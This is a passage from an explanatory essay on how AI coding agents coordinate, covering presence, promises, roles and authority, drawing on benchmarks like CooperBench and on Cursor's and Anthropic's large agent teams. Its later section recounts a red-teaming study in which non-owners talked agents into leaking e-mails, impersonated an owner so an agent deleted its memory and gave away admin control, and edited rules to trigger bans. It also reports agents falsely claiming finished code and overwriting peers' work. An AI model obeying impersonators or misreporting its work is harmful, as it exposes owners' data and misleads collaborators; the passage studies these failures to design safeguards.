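The communication oracle did better partly because the agents settled who would edit the disputed code. They agreed on this in 85% of its contradictory runs. Those runs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. In 15% of runs, one agent did both jobs while the other withdrew.

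### Why edit history led to more overwriting

In every hand-off, the second agent knew that another agent had already worked on the program. In some hand-offs, it could also read the edit history, which showed what the earlier agent had changed. The researchers counted an overwrite when the second agent removed at least half the lines that its predecessor had just added. The share of hand-offs with an overwrite rose from 15% to 30% when the second agent could read the history, although the researchers had expected the history to help it preserve the earlier work.

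The transcripts suggest a reason. Suppose B opens the sorting program after A has finished and finds a call that ignores case. Without the history, B may assume the program works that way and add its descending option. But if the history shows that another agent wrote the line ten minutes ago, B may mistake it for a failed attempt at B's own task and replace it.

The history also made it easier for agents to restore their own earlier code. When each agent had two turns, one agent restored lines the other had removed in 39% of runs with the history, compared with 15% without it. Agents used Git's commands for restoring old versions in 31% of these cases with the history and 7% without it.

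The overwrite measure compares text, so it also counts rewrites that keep the old behaviour. But joint success was 26% in runs with an overwrite and 55% in runs without one, so the lost lines often mattered, although harder tasks may also have caused more overwrites and more failures. The history itself had a smaller effect on joint success. On contradictory tasks with A going first, it lowered the open-weight average significantly, from 60% to 53%, while the drop for Opus from 54% to 50% was not significant.

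The second agent could tell that someone had been there and what they had done, but not that they had been working on a separate request. A designer could add that to the presence record, for example as "another agent, working for a different developer on a different request". This precaution seems easy to implement, but ParallACT did not test it.

### What presence information can do

Presence information can help an agent decide whether to send a message, wait for an answer or go ahead alone. But A still needs B's requirement or B's code to know what to write in the sorting call. Knowing that B is running is useful mainly because A then knows where to get them and how soon.

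Informal awareness can do more for a person in charge of several agents, who already knows what each one is for. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), people rated their own ability to notice that an agent had finished, stalled or needed input. With a tool that supported monitoring and coordination, the average rating rose from 3.63 to 6.19 out of 7. In exploratory analyses, better monitoring was associated with feeling more efficient, while better coordination, such as understanding how the tasks depended on each other, was associated with measured productivity.

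ParallACT may also understate the value of presence information for agents. Mediratta and colleagues chose only tasks that required coordination, so their results do not show how often agents get in each other's way in ordinary work. In many real jobs, an agent has no peer, or its peer is working on an unrelated part of the program. An agent that knew this would avoid sending needless messages and waiting for replies, but ParallACT can't measure that benefit because it includes no such jobs.

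The benchmark also used only pairs of agents. In a pair, an agent told that "another agent is working here" knows whom to contact. In a team of fifty, it would have to work out which of the other 49 mattered to it, and a longer list of names would not help much.

### Presence entries for the sorting job

Agent A needs three entries, one for each fact.

| Part | Does B exist? | Is B active? | When will B read? |
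|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is another agent changing this program, and for which developer? | Is B running, waiting or finished? | When will B's harness next show it a message? |
| Source | A register where the harness records each agent and its developer when the agent starts. | The status that B's harness records, with the time. | The delivery setting of B's harness. |
| Update rule | A's harness checks when A starts and just before A's first edit. | A's harness checks before A sends a message, and alerts A if the status changes while A waits. | A's harness checks when A first learns of B, and again if B restarts. |
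| Decision | If B exists, A asks what B is changing before it edits the sorting call, and treats B's edits as part of a separate request. If not, A goes ahead. | If B has finished, A reads B's code instead of sending a question. If B is running or waiting, A uses the next entry. | If B will read the question before its first edit, A sends it. If not, A lets B finish and then adds its own change to B's version. |
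| Test | A tester starts B after A has started but before A's first edit. A fails if it edits the call without contacting B. | B finishes just before A would send its question. A fails if it waits for an answer or overwrites B's change. | The tester sets B to read messages only after finishing. A fails if it edits before B has saved, or if either change is missing at the end. |

As with the workspace awareness entry, the designer should also run the job without B to check that A changes the sorting call straight away.

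Each wait also needs a time limit, because B may crash or lose its connection without recording that it has stopped. Claude Code, for example, cancels a request for an idle notice after 12 hours and tells the agent that made the request. For a two-line change to a sorting function, a few minutes would be more sensible. When the time runs out, A can tell its developer that it has heard nothing from B.

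If B has these entries too, each agent may see that the other is running and wait for it to finish. In some ParallACT runs, each agent left the merging to the other, so neither did it. The designer therefore also needs a rule about which agent goes first. For example, the agent that registered earlier could make its edit while the other waits.

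## Social awareness: what a teammate has understood, intends and promised

Suppose agent A knows that B is running and reads its messages promptly. A asks B to keep the case-insensitive setting in the sorting call, and B replies "Sounds good." Social awareness includes knowing whether B understood which setting A meant and whether B will write it, and A can't tell either from this reply.

### How people know they have been understood

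Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use the term "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share when they do something together. In their example, Alan and Barbara are playing a Mozart piano duet. They must play the same piece, start together, agree on how loud "forte" is and adjust to each other's tempo. Clark and Brennan write that people have to update their common ground "moment by moment" to do this.

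In Garden Patch's summary of the chapter, a contribution to the common ground is incomplete until the listener gives some evidence of understanding it. This evidence can be continued attention, an acknowledgement, a paraphrase or a relevant reply. A paraphrase is stronger evidence than a nod, since it shows what the listener took the remark to mean and people can nod without having followed.

People look for more evidence that they have been understood when more depends on it. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan imagines Don and Michael arranging to meet at a restaurant. If Don will be at the bar anyway and it hardly matters when Michael arrives, Don needs less evidence that Michael has understood the time. By the same reasoning, A can accept a casual "OK" about the wording of a comment, but should seek more evidence before leaving the sorting call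 to B.

Text removes much of the evidence that people rely on. Course slides from the University of Calgary compare what each medium provides. People talking face to face share a place and can see and hear each other as they speak. In chat, they still communicate in real time but can't see or hear each other. E-mail isn't in real time either, and offers only the chance to reread a message and to revise it before sending. Messages between agents are mostly like e-mail. A reply can be more specific than a nod, though, because B can send back the exact line of code it intends to write.

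### How people misread silence

In *The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration*, Cramton (2001) studied what happens when this evidence is missing. Thirteen teams of six graduate students spent seven weeks planning an internet business. Each team had two students from each of three universities, two in the United States and one in Canada, Australia or Portugal. Cramton used 1,649 e-mails to trace who had received what, then compared this with the students' own accounts.

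Silence caused trouble in all 13 teams, and serious trouble in six. At different times it meant that someone agreed, strongly disagreed, didn't care, was away, had technical problems, was busy, didn't know how to raise a sensitive matter, hadn't noticed the question or hadn't realised that anyone wanted an answer. These silences all looked the same to the teammates waiting for a reply, who had to guess the cause.

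They often guessed wrong. After one team voted on its business idea, the American members took their Portuguese partners' silence for consent, but the Portuguese students felt that the others had decided everything without them, and they were waiting for instructions. In another team, the Americans thought the time difference with Portugal was six hours when it was five, so the Portuguese students kept arriving for online meetings and finding nobody there. One team member put the missed meetings down to "unwillingness to work", and the team took two weeks and four meetings to find the mistake.

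Cramton argues that people know far more about their own circumstances than about a distant partner's, so when the partner fails to respond, they think of a character flaw more easily than a wrong address or a local holiday. They can hold on to that judgement even after discovering the mistake behind it. One student, Paul, had left his teammate Don off a mailing list, so Don missed six of Paul's messages. When Don then proposed a different chat room from Paul's, Paul took it as resentment. He kept describing the episode as a power struggle even after he had found the error.

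Cramton looked for episodes of conflict and confusion, so the study is better evidence of how such misreadings arise than of how common they are in other teams. Cramton also found that the information problems mainly damaged relationships, with no obvious direct link between particular problems and the teams' grades.

An agent can mistake silence for consent as easily as a person can. B may be silent because its harness has not shown it the message or because B has finished, and A can use the presence entries to rule out both. Silence after B has read the message is still ambiguous, so the safest rule is that A never counts silence as agreement, however long it lasts.

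### From a message to a kept promise

For an agent, social awareness comes down to four facts:

1. B has read A's message.
2. B has accepted A's proposal.
3. B has made a promise that is still outstanding.
4. Evidence shows that B has kept the promise.

None of them guarantees the next. B can read a request and reject it, or accept it and then forget.

A useful record of a promise includes its terms as well as the fact that a teammate agreed. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from earlier research on software agents: a commitment specifies who owes what to whom, under what condition, by when, and what would release them. In the sorting job, B might owe A a case-insensitive sort if B edits the sorting call. B would have to deliver it before reporting that it has finished, unless A withdraws the request.

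Agents sometimes make promises they have no way to keep. Tang and colleagues gave chatbots 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow. When they had no tools for acting later, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of responses, either promising something they couldn't do or claiming they had already done it. GPT-6.1 Sol, which also judged the responses, failed in 4.4%. These promises were made to users, but an agent can make the same mistake with a teammate. B might promise to look at the sorting call again after A's next edit, even though B's harness will shut B down as soon as B finishes. A designer can see this from B's settings before A relies on the promise.

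An agent may choose to break a promise it could keep. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simple games. The researchers assigned each model a publicly announced move, told the model what it was, and then had the model choose its actual move in private. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. Because the announcements were assigned and many of the games rewarded a change of move, this figure is a poor guide to how often coding agents break promises. But it does suggest that A should record what B announced separately from what B did.

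### CooperBench: two agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pairs of agents could turn conversation into working code. The benchmark has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent has to add one feature to the same program and can't see the description of the other's. The researchers confirmed that the features were compatible by writing a joint solution for each set that passed every test. But in 77.3% of tasks, their own solutions for the separate features conflict.

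The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. Their harness puts each message into the recipient's next step, so an agent doesn't have to remember to check for messages. At the end, software merges the two copies and runs the tests for both features.

The table shows the percentage of tasks in which both features worked.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
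|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 28 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 26 | 27 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36 | 14 | 15 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22 | 13 | 15 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Khatua and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time when they split two jobs between them, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both. Letting agents message each other did not significantly change any model's success rate, although they spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages.

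The messages did significantly reduce merge conflicts for four of the five models. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 14% of tasks without messages and 20% with them. But with a cruder merge that keeps both agents' lines wherever they clash, the pairs succeeded in 27% of tasks in both conditions. So the agents were largely using their messages to prevent conflicts that a mechanical rule could have resolved.

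### Agreeing where to edit and agreeing what to build

Khatua and colleagues distinguish "spatial" coordination, which settles who edits which lines, from "semantic" coordination, which settles what the code should do. One of their cases closely resembles the sorting job. Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates, has a function that sorts items and groups them by an attribute such as city. Agent 1 had to add a `case_sensitive` option, off by default, so that "CA" and "ca" would normally count as the same place. Agent 2 had to add a `reverse` option, which puts the groups in descending order.

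Both options belong in the function's signature, the code that names a function and lists its arguments. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. They agreed on who would edit lines 1161 to 1230 and where the second option should go. Agent 1 mentioned that `case_sensitive` should default to `False`, but Agent 2 never confirmed it. To avoid a conflict, Agent 2 put both options into its own version, then reported a signature with `case_sensitive=True`. Neither agent noticed the difference, and the task failed.

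Khatua and colleagues say that one message giving the exact text `case_sensitive: bool = False` would have prevented the failure. That seems optimistic, because Agent 1 had already stated the right value and Agent 2's report clearly showed the wrong one. Somebody also had to compare the two. In Clark and Brennan's terms, Agent 1 presented the default but never got evidence that Agent 2 had accepted it.

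The instructions may have encouraged the agents to concentrate on the location of their edits. They told each agent to prevent merge conflicts, name exact files and line ranges, and share its approach early, but didn't mention agreeing on default values or on how the two features should behave together. Khatua and colleagues report that rewording the instructions helped only marginally, though the revisions they describe mainly aimed to avoid conflicts.

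A merge can also succeed and still break the program. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of one agent renaming a field while another writes code that uses the old name. The two agents have edited different lines, so Git reports no conflict.

### Why the pairs failed

CooperBench examined the records of 50 failed runs to find the causes. It attributed 42% of the failures to expectation, meaning one agent had explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. Another 32% came from commitment, where an agent did not do what it had promised. The remaining 26% came from communication, including questions that went unanswered. In one run, an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no reply, and both agents carried on anyway. The exact shares are uncertain, because choosing a single cause for each run takes judgement and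 50 runs is a small sample, but all three problems were common.

In one case of a broken promise, agent A told its partner that it would add two new arguments, `fallback_processor` and `max_batch_size`, to the code that sets up an object. It later reported that both were in place on line 26. The partner was working on a separate copy and couldn't check. After the merge, only `fallback_processor` was there, so when the tests tried to use `max_batch_size`, the program stopped with an error about an unexpected argument.

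Here, a social awareness record containing only "A has promised" would have been accurate but useless. Even adding "A says it has finished" would have misled the partner. The record also needed to include what line 26 actually contained.

In other runs, the agents had the information and ignored it. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which Agent A warned Agent B, partly in capitals, that adding A's section of the code to B's own copy would cause a conflict. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's part. The merged program kept B's incorrect version of A's code, and A's tests failed. B's reply showed that it had read the warning, so more evidence of that would not have helped.

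Khatua and colleagues suggest a reason for such failures. Developers train models to distrust claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them, but agents on separate copies have to rely on what a partner says about code they can't see. The study did not test this hypothesis, but it is one more reason to give agents something they can check.

### Making promises checkable

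CooperBench proposes that agents back their promises with things a partner can verify, such as a pasted function signature, the exact place where code will be inserted, or a check of the combined program before anyone declares the work safe. Stanford HAI's article calls these "contract-like agreements complete with signatures", but the signatures in CooperBench are code, not names signed on a document.

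CooperBench bases this proposal on successful runs, where agents tended to make specific commitments and both confirmed them, but it did not test the proposal in an experiment. In the failed run with the two arguments, copying line 26 from the file would have exposed the missing `max_batch_size`. If the agent had typed the line from memory, it might well have included both arguments, as its report did. In the failed Jinja run, Agent 2 did send its signature, but nobody compared it with what Agent 1 had said.

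So the harness should copy the code from the file itself, preferably as a diff, which lists exactly which lines have changed. Something must then compare the diff with the promise, and should do so again after the merge, because the merge may drop a promised line. If a line is missing after the merge, only the earlier diff can show whether the agent ever wrote it. Even a correct diff doesn't show how the code behaves, so the harness should also run a test where it can.

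Other work supports leaving the check to software. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave new teams of agents working rules that earlier teams had developed, mostly about reviewing, merging and releasing code. The new teams' programs behaved correctly in 25.4% of checks with no inherited rules, 34.6% when the agents could read the rules, and 41.2% when the rules were also built into the software that chose and checked the agents' actions.

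What software can check depends on what it records. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) turned the written policies in a test of customer-service agents into 30 promises that software could check from the agents' tool calls and the results. Software could check more once the harness also recorded whether the customer had approved the exact database change. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes a system in which coding agents declare their intended changes and software enforces the declarations, but its trial on CooperBench tasks was only planned.

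Checkable promises most directly address the 32% of failures that the researchers attributed to commitment. They can't help when an agent never answers, because there is no promise to check. They may help a little with expectation failures, since a diff is harder to overlook than a plan, but an agent can still ignore it.

### Larger teams and newer models

Khatua and colleagues also tried larger teams on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The tasks came from only three sets and were evidently easier than average for a pair. Part of the fall may also come from larger teams having more features that all had to work. If each extra agent added one feature, and each feature had the same independent chance of working, 68.6% for two agents would become about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual results were worse, which fits the idea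 that coordination gets harder as the number of relationships to keep track of grows, from one between two agents to six among four.

The decline was less steep in *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning physical tasks together. Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four.

Developers have since replaced all the leading models in the January study, and later results on the same benchmark are better. CooperBench (2026), in a results page dated 23 May, reports that one GPT-5.5 agent given both features succeeded in 56% of tasks, while two equal agents who could fetch each other's code through Git succeeded in 51%. The gap had shrunk from about 20 percentage points to five, though the agents had better tools as well as a better model. In 32% of the pairs, the agents copied each other's work so thoroughly that their code was identical and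 contained only one of the two features.

Teams with a lead agent, a shared task list and a shared page for notes did better than a single agent, at 61%. In a smaller trial of about 50 tasks, removing the notes cut successes from 31 to 15, and removing the task list cut them to 20. Successes rose to 35 without the team's protocol, under which the lead had spent time chasing its partner to mark items as done. A shared record seems to have helped more than repeated requests for confirmation. But these teams also had a lead that combined the code, so the improvement over a single agent can't all be attributed to the record.

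Relic scored higher still, with 371 successes in 469 tasks, or 79.1%. Du and colleagues had excluded 183 tasks they judged broken. If those tasks were also impossible in January, the early scores were too low for both single agents and pairs. On 47 tasks where all the systems used the same model, a single agent succeeded 26 times and Relic 28 times, while an ordinary pair did worse than the single agent. A well-organised pair could therefore at least keep up with one agent, but a lead of two tasks is too small to prove that it does better.

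### Is this still social awareness?

Social awareness originally meant noticing a listener's attention, interest and mood. Knowing whether B has read a message, or whether it agrees, is close to that sense. An outstanding promise is further from it, because the promise still holds after the conversation has ended and B's attention has moved elsewhere. A promise also needs its terms written down, whereas a person can sense a colleague losing interest without any record. Tang and colleagues recount that researchers on software agents first treated commitment as an agent's persistence in its own intentions, and later as a relation between agents. The later view is social, but it came from a different tradition than the original idea of social awareness.

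The evidence that B has kept its promise belongs at least partly to workspace awareness, since it consists of B's changes to the file. Watching B's edits can also help A predict what B will do next when B has promised nothing.

The word "social" has another meaning in research on personal assistants. *Towards Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents* (Kola, Jonker and colleagues, 2022) uses "social situation awareness" for an assistant's understanding of its user's social life, such as the difference between dinner with a friend and dinner with a prospective employer. An agent could be excellent at this without knowing what its teammate had promised.

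Promises fit under the social heading because they arise in conversation and an agent can use them to judge what it may rely on. But a designer who started from the 1996 definition would probably write entries only for attention and agreement. CooperBench suggests that leaving out promises would miss some of the most serious failures.

### Social entries for the sorting job

Suppose A and B have told each other what they need. A proposes that B save the line `sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=descending)`, which meets both requests, while A does not edit the call. A then needs four entries.

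| Part | Has B read the proposal? | Has B accepted it? | What does B still owe A? | Has B kept its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Has B's harness shown B the message with the proposed line? | Has B agreed to save exactly that line? | Is B's promise still open, and when does it fall due? | Does B's saved version contain the line, and does it work? |
| Source | The delivery record of B's harness. | B's reply, which must repeat the line. | A record of who owes what to whom, by when, and what would cancel it. | The file itself and a trial run, not B's report. |
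| Update rule | B's harness notifies A when it delivers the message. | A's harness checks when B replies and when A's time limit runs out. | The harness updates the record when B promises, withdraws or finishes. | The harness checks when B saves the call, and again after any merge. |
| Decision | If B hasn't read it, A doesn't treat silence as an answer and goes back to the presence entries. | If B repeats the line, A leaves the call to B. If B changes it, A replies. If B says nothing, A has no agreement. | While the promise is open, A works on other things but doesn't report success. | If the line is there and works, A finishes. If not, A adds its setting to B's version. |
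| Test | A tester holds the message back. A fails if it records an agreement. | B replies only "Sounds good." A fails if it doesn't ask B to confirm the line. | B stops without saving. A fails if it reports success or waits for ever. | B reports success but leaves out `key=str.lower`. A passes only if the finished program gives Zoe, bob, adam. |

The designer should also run the job with a B that keeps its promise. A should then leave the sorting call alone and finish without asking for further confirmation.

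Before A accepts the promise, its harness should check that B can still edit the file and will run long enough to do so. B needs a matching record so that it knows A is relying on the line. If B's developer drops the request for descending order, B may no longer have a reason to touch the sorting call. B must then tell A that it is withdrawing the promise, so that A can make the change itself.

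## Group-structural awareness: roles, ownership and authority

Suppose B has promised to save the combined sorting line, and A receives a message to drop the case-insensitive setting. If A's developer sent it, A should release B from the promise. If B's developer sent it to make B's job easier, A should carry on as before. A can run B's code to find out whether it works, but A needs group-structural awareness to know whether the sender has the authority to cancel part of A's job.

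### Four facts under one heading

A designer needs to separate four kinds of fact here, because they come from different places and go out of date at different speeds:

1. Membership: which agents and people belong to the team.
2. Division of labour: who is responsible for which part of the work.
3. Ability: what each member can do.
4. Authority: whose instructions count, and on what matters.

A job title can lead an agent to confuse a teammate's role, skill and authority. If agent A hears that agent C is "the planner", it may assume that C divides up the work, that C is good at this, and that A must do what C says. Any one of these could be false while the others are true.

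The 1996 definition doesn't mention ability, but a team can't divide its work sensibly without knowing what each member can do. *A Framework to Manage the Complex Organization of Collaborating* (Johnson, Hourizi and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a group that has to build a wall. The group needs either bricks, mortar and members who can lay bricks, or a member who can transport a ready-made wall to the site.

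A new employee may take months to learn who actually handles the invoices and who is good with spreadsheets. With agents, someone can write down who is on the team, what each member does and what each is able to do before the work starts, because whoever sets up an agent chooses its task, model and tools. The tools matter as much as the model. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes two agents, Doug and Mira, that both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Doug had learned to download research papers and tried to teach Mira, but some of the advice failed because Mira's machine had no web browser. They discovered this by trial and error, although a list of installed programs would have shown it immediately.

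Such a list needs updating when an agent joins, stops or gets a new task, but a harness is involved in all of these events and can record them.

Authority is harder to settle in advance. A's developer can write down a rule at the start, such as "only I may change what you have to build". But somebody still has to work out, for every request, who sent it and whether what it asks for, such as dropping the setting, counts as changing what A has to build.

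### What a member of a large group needs to know

In a group of five, each member can often follow the goals, activities and abilities of all the others. Johnson and colleagues argue that in a large group, nobody can do this or needs to. A thousand members form 499,500 pairs, but if a new member joins a distant sub-group, most of the others can carry on as before.

Each member needs to know how to reach its own managers, subordinates and contacts in other sub-groups, when someone new takes one of those roles, and how its actions affect those members' goals. The table applies this to agent teams, and its last row covers agents such as A and B that have no manager.

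| Role | What it needs to know about the group |
|---|---|
| Worker | Who assigns its tasks, how to reach them, and whose work its edits affect |
| Manager | Who its subordinates are, what each can do, what each is responsible for, and who sets the overall goal |
| Middle manager | The same facts about its subordinates, who its own manager is, and what to pass on in each direction |
| Contact for another sub-group | Who its counterpart is, how to reach it, and what that sub-group is trying to achieve |
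| Peer without a manager | Which agents edit the same files, whom each works for, and how the group settles disputes |

This arrangement works only if the members in key roles understand the effects that the others can't see. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that sending everything through a middle manager can create a bottleneck, and that members on either side may know less about each other.

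They add that members from different organisations may disagree about the group's structure. A's developer might assume that the first agent to start work on a function owns it, while B's developer assumes that whoever originally wrote the function does. Each agent's record would then be complete and consistent but contradict the other's.

The framework is a list of requirements. In 2010 Johnson and colleagues still planned to build simulations to test it, so better evidence comes from companies that have since run large teams of agents.

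### Cursor: from equal agents to planners and workers

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, began with a team of agents with equal status. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the company's developers thought a fixed plan would be too rigid for a large project. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock, which reserves something for one user at a time, was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

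The agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Some failed while still holding a lock, and others changed the file without taking one. The file could therefore show an agent in charge of a task that nobody was working on.

Cursor then let every agent read the file freely but rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since that agent last read it. A's harness protects the sorting call the same way. Cursor's new rule was simpler and more reliable, but the agents now made small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks. The record of who was doing what had improved, but no agent was responsible for the hard parts or for making the whole program work.

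The third design gave agents different roles. Planners studied the program and created tasks. They could also start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker took a task, finished it and submitted the result without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. With this design, hundreds of workers could submit changes to the same copy of the program with few conflicts. In one project, the agents spent almost a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code.

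A worker in this team can ignore the other workers. Cursor also tried an integrator agent to check quality and resolve conflicts, but dropped it because it held up the workers, who could already resolve conflicts themselves.

Lin makes a good case for assigning responsibility but doesn't show how much the roles contributed. Cursor reported no trial in which only the structure changed, and the number of lines of code is a poor measure of the browser's quality. Lin also writes that the wording of the agents' instructions mattered more than either the harness or the model.

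Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar difference. Agents can work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, with well-defined requests and results, but they struggle as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A and B are peers of this kind. Cursor could put a planner in charge because all the agents worked for Cursor, but a planner could direct both A and B only if both developers agreed.

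### Anthropic: one lead and 999 helpers

In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written in Lean, a language that lets software verify mathematical arguments line by line. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

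The Prove2Me platform solved the problem by keeping a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements agents had split it into. Agents could query the graph to find unproved pieces that were ready for work. Each statement also had its own file, so agents rarely had reason to edit the same one.

Anthropic then tried the job again without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct the work. This time it used one lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. The lead had instructions to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers had instructions to expect work from the lead and to ask it when a task was unclear. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a database.

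A database is better than a text file for recording who has claimed each task because it supports transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. A helper can check that a task is free and claim it in a single transaction, so two helpers can't both claim the same task. The record also stays available after the helper that wrote it has stopped.

Before the final run, when Anthropic had about 100 agents sharing one computer, more than half of the runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and staff had to stop or restart them. In the final run, each agent had its own virtual machine. This solved the resource problem, but agents couldn't see each other's files directly, which made the shared database and code repository more important.

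The team finished in 28.7 hours. It produced about a third as much text as the September team, and its proof was a seventh as long. The lead and the database don't fully explain these results, because the agents also used a newer model and received 47 proved results from the earlier work. The task also made group structure unusually easy to manage. The agents started with a list of 60 statements, and Lean could check every proof, so nobody had to know which helpers were good at mathematics before accepting their work. A team writing a company's pricing policy would have no such checker.

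Both companies ended up with a small number of agents that divide the work and a large number that need to know only their own part. They keep the rest of the structure in different places. Cursor can add layers of sub-planners, like the middle managers in the 2010 framework. Anthropic specified a single lead and gave the whole team a database. A lead with 999 helpers can't keep all their assignments in its context window, but it can look up the one it needs in the database.

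### Agent cards

A and B's developers may work for different companies, with no shared database to look in. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in 2025, lets agents in this situation delegate work to each other. Each agent publishes an agent card, a small file at a standard web address. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the card states who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate (prove one's identity to it).

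According to the A2A Project's documentation, an agent reads another agent's card to decide whether that agent suits a task. For each of the agent's skills, the card gives a name, a description, examples, and the kinds of input and output the skill handles. The first agent has to rely on this information because A2A treats the other agent as opaque. As Ghumare notes, an agent that delegates work doesn't see the other's tools, memory, model or plan.

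A card is therefore a useful source on an agent's abilities, but much of it consists of unverified claims by an interested party. Ghumare compares the skill examples to "product copy" because they help determine who sends the agent work. Some technical features are easier to check. For example, if a card doesn't offer notifications when a task changes, the agent must return a specific error to anyone who requests them. There is no similar check on whether an agent that lists "Python sorting" as a skill is good at it.

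Cards leave out much of the group's structure. Google Cloud's list of fields for an earlier version includes the agent's name, provider, skills and security requirements. Neither that list nor Ghumare's sample card for the current version has a field for the agent's role in a team, the parts of a job it is responsible for or the people whose instructions it must follow. This is reasonable, because one agent may work for many clients at once and have a different role for each. But it means A could read all of B's card without learning which of them should edit the sorting call.

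A card also can't establish a client's authority. The card is public so that new clients can find the agent, but a client may have to authenticate before sending the agent work. Authentication establishes who the client is, but somebody must still decide what that client may ask for.

### Agents that obeyed the wrong person

The study that included Doug and Mira was mainly about what happens when the wrong people give agents instructions. Shapira and colleagues gave six agents e-mail accounts, access to a group chat service and control of their own computers. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. Most of them did not own the agent they were dealing with.

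When people who weren't the owner asked agents to run commands, move files or pass on information, the agents complied with most requests that didn't look harmful. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 e-mails, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and then the full text of nine.

The agents' instructions named their owners, so a record of ownership alone was not enough to prevent this. The agents also needed a record of what everyone else could ask for. For example, it might have allowed anyone to ask the agent a general question, but only the owner to ask for the contents of the mailbox. Software would also have had to check each request against this record, because an agent under pressure might overlook it.

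In another case, a researcher changed their display name to the owner's. The agent noticed the trick in the channel where they had already been talking, because the account's permanent ID had not changed. When the researcher opened a new private channel, the agent had no access to the earlier conversation and accepted the display name as proof of identity. It then deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the researcher administrative control.

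Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent account ID in the agent's instructions, so that the agent can compare it in every channel. They describe this as a partial remedy, since other services may not have a stable ID to compare. It would also fail if somebody took over the owner's real account. Two agents received an e-mail claiming that an impostor now controlled their owner's accounts. They correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the owner through the same account that the e-mail said was compromised. A second way to reach the owner, agreed in advance, would have given them an independent check.

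A record of authority can cause harm if the wrong people can change it. One agent helped a researcher write rules for a chat server and saved a link to them in its memory. The researcher, who wasn't the agent's owner, could edit the rules and later added a list of people to ban. The agent then removed members from the server. A's list of who may instruct it should therefore be stored where only A's developer can edit it. Even A shouldn't be able to, because somebody could persuade A to change the list.

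These cases show that such failures can happen, but they don't measure how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and had given the agents very broad permissions. The agents also resisted several attempts. In one episode, Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, but Mira agreed to it. When the two agents later discussed the request, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was testing them both. Mira then decided to stop complying and asked their owner for guidance. A teammate's warning can evidently help, although it can't replace the owner's decision.

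### Why the harness should check

Shapira and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent picture of whom the agent serves, whom it deals with, whom its actions may affect and what it owes to each. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully.

Better instructions can supply some of this information, but a language model receives its instructions and everybody's messages as text in the same context window, so a forged message from A's developer may look just like a real one. The harness can do better by looking up the account that sent a message before the model reads it, labeling the message with the sender's verified identity, and blocking any action that the sender is not authorized to request.

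Checking every action is practical even in a very large team. In Anthropic's run with 1,000 agents, an automatic classifier reviewed each command and file edit before it took effect. Martin describes this as a safety measure, not a check on who requested the action.

The harness can establish that B's developer sent a message, but A may have to judge what the message would mean for its own job. A should also consider requests that don't come from its own developer. If B asks A to keep the `reverse` argument, A should agree, because the finished program has to meet both developers' requirements and this request doesn't compromise those of A's developer. If B asks A to drop the case-insensitive setting, A should refuse and, if B persists, tell its own developer. If B says that A's developer has already approved the change, A should confirm this with the developer directly, since B may have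 misunderstood.

### When roles change during the job

The record an agent reads at the start of a task may be out of date by the time it acts. Suppose A's developer, Priya, hands the project to a colleague, Tom, at noon. If A still has the morning's record in its context window, it may refuse Tom's instructions, which wastes time, or obey an instruction from Priya that Tom would have rejected, which could do more damage. A's harness should therefore look up the current record whenever a request arrives, and again just before any action that A can't undo.

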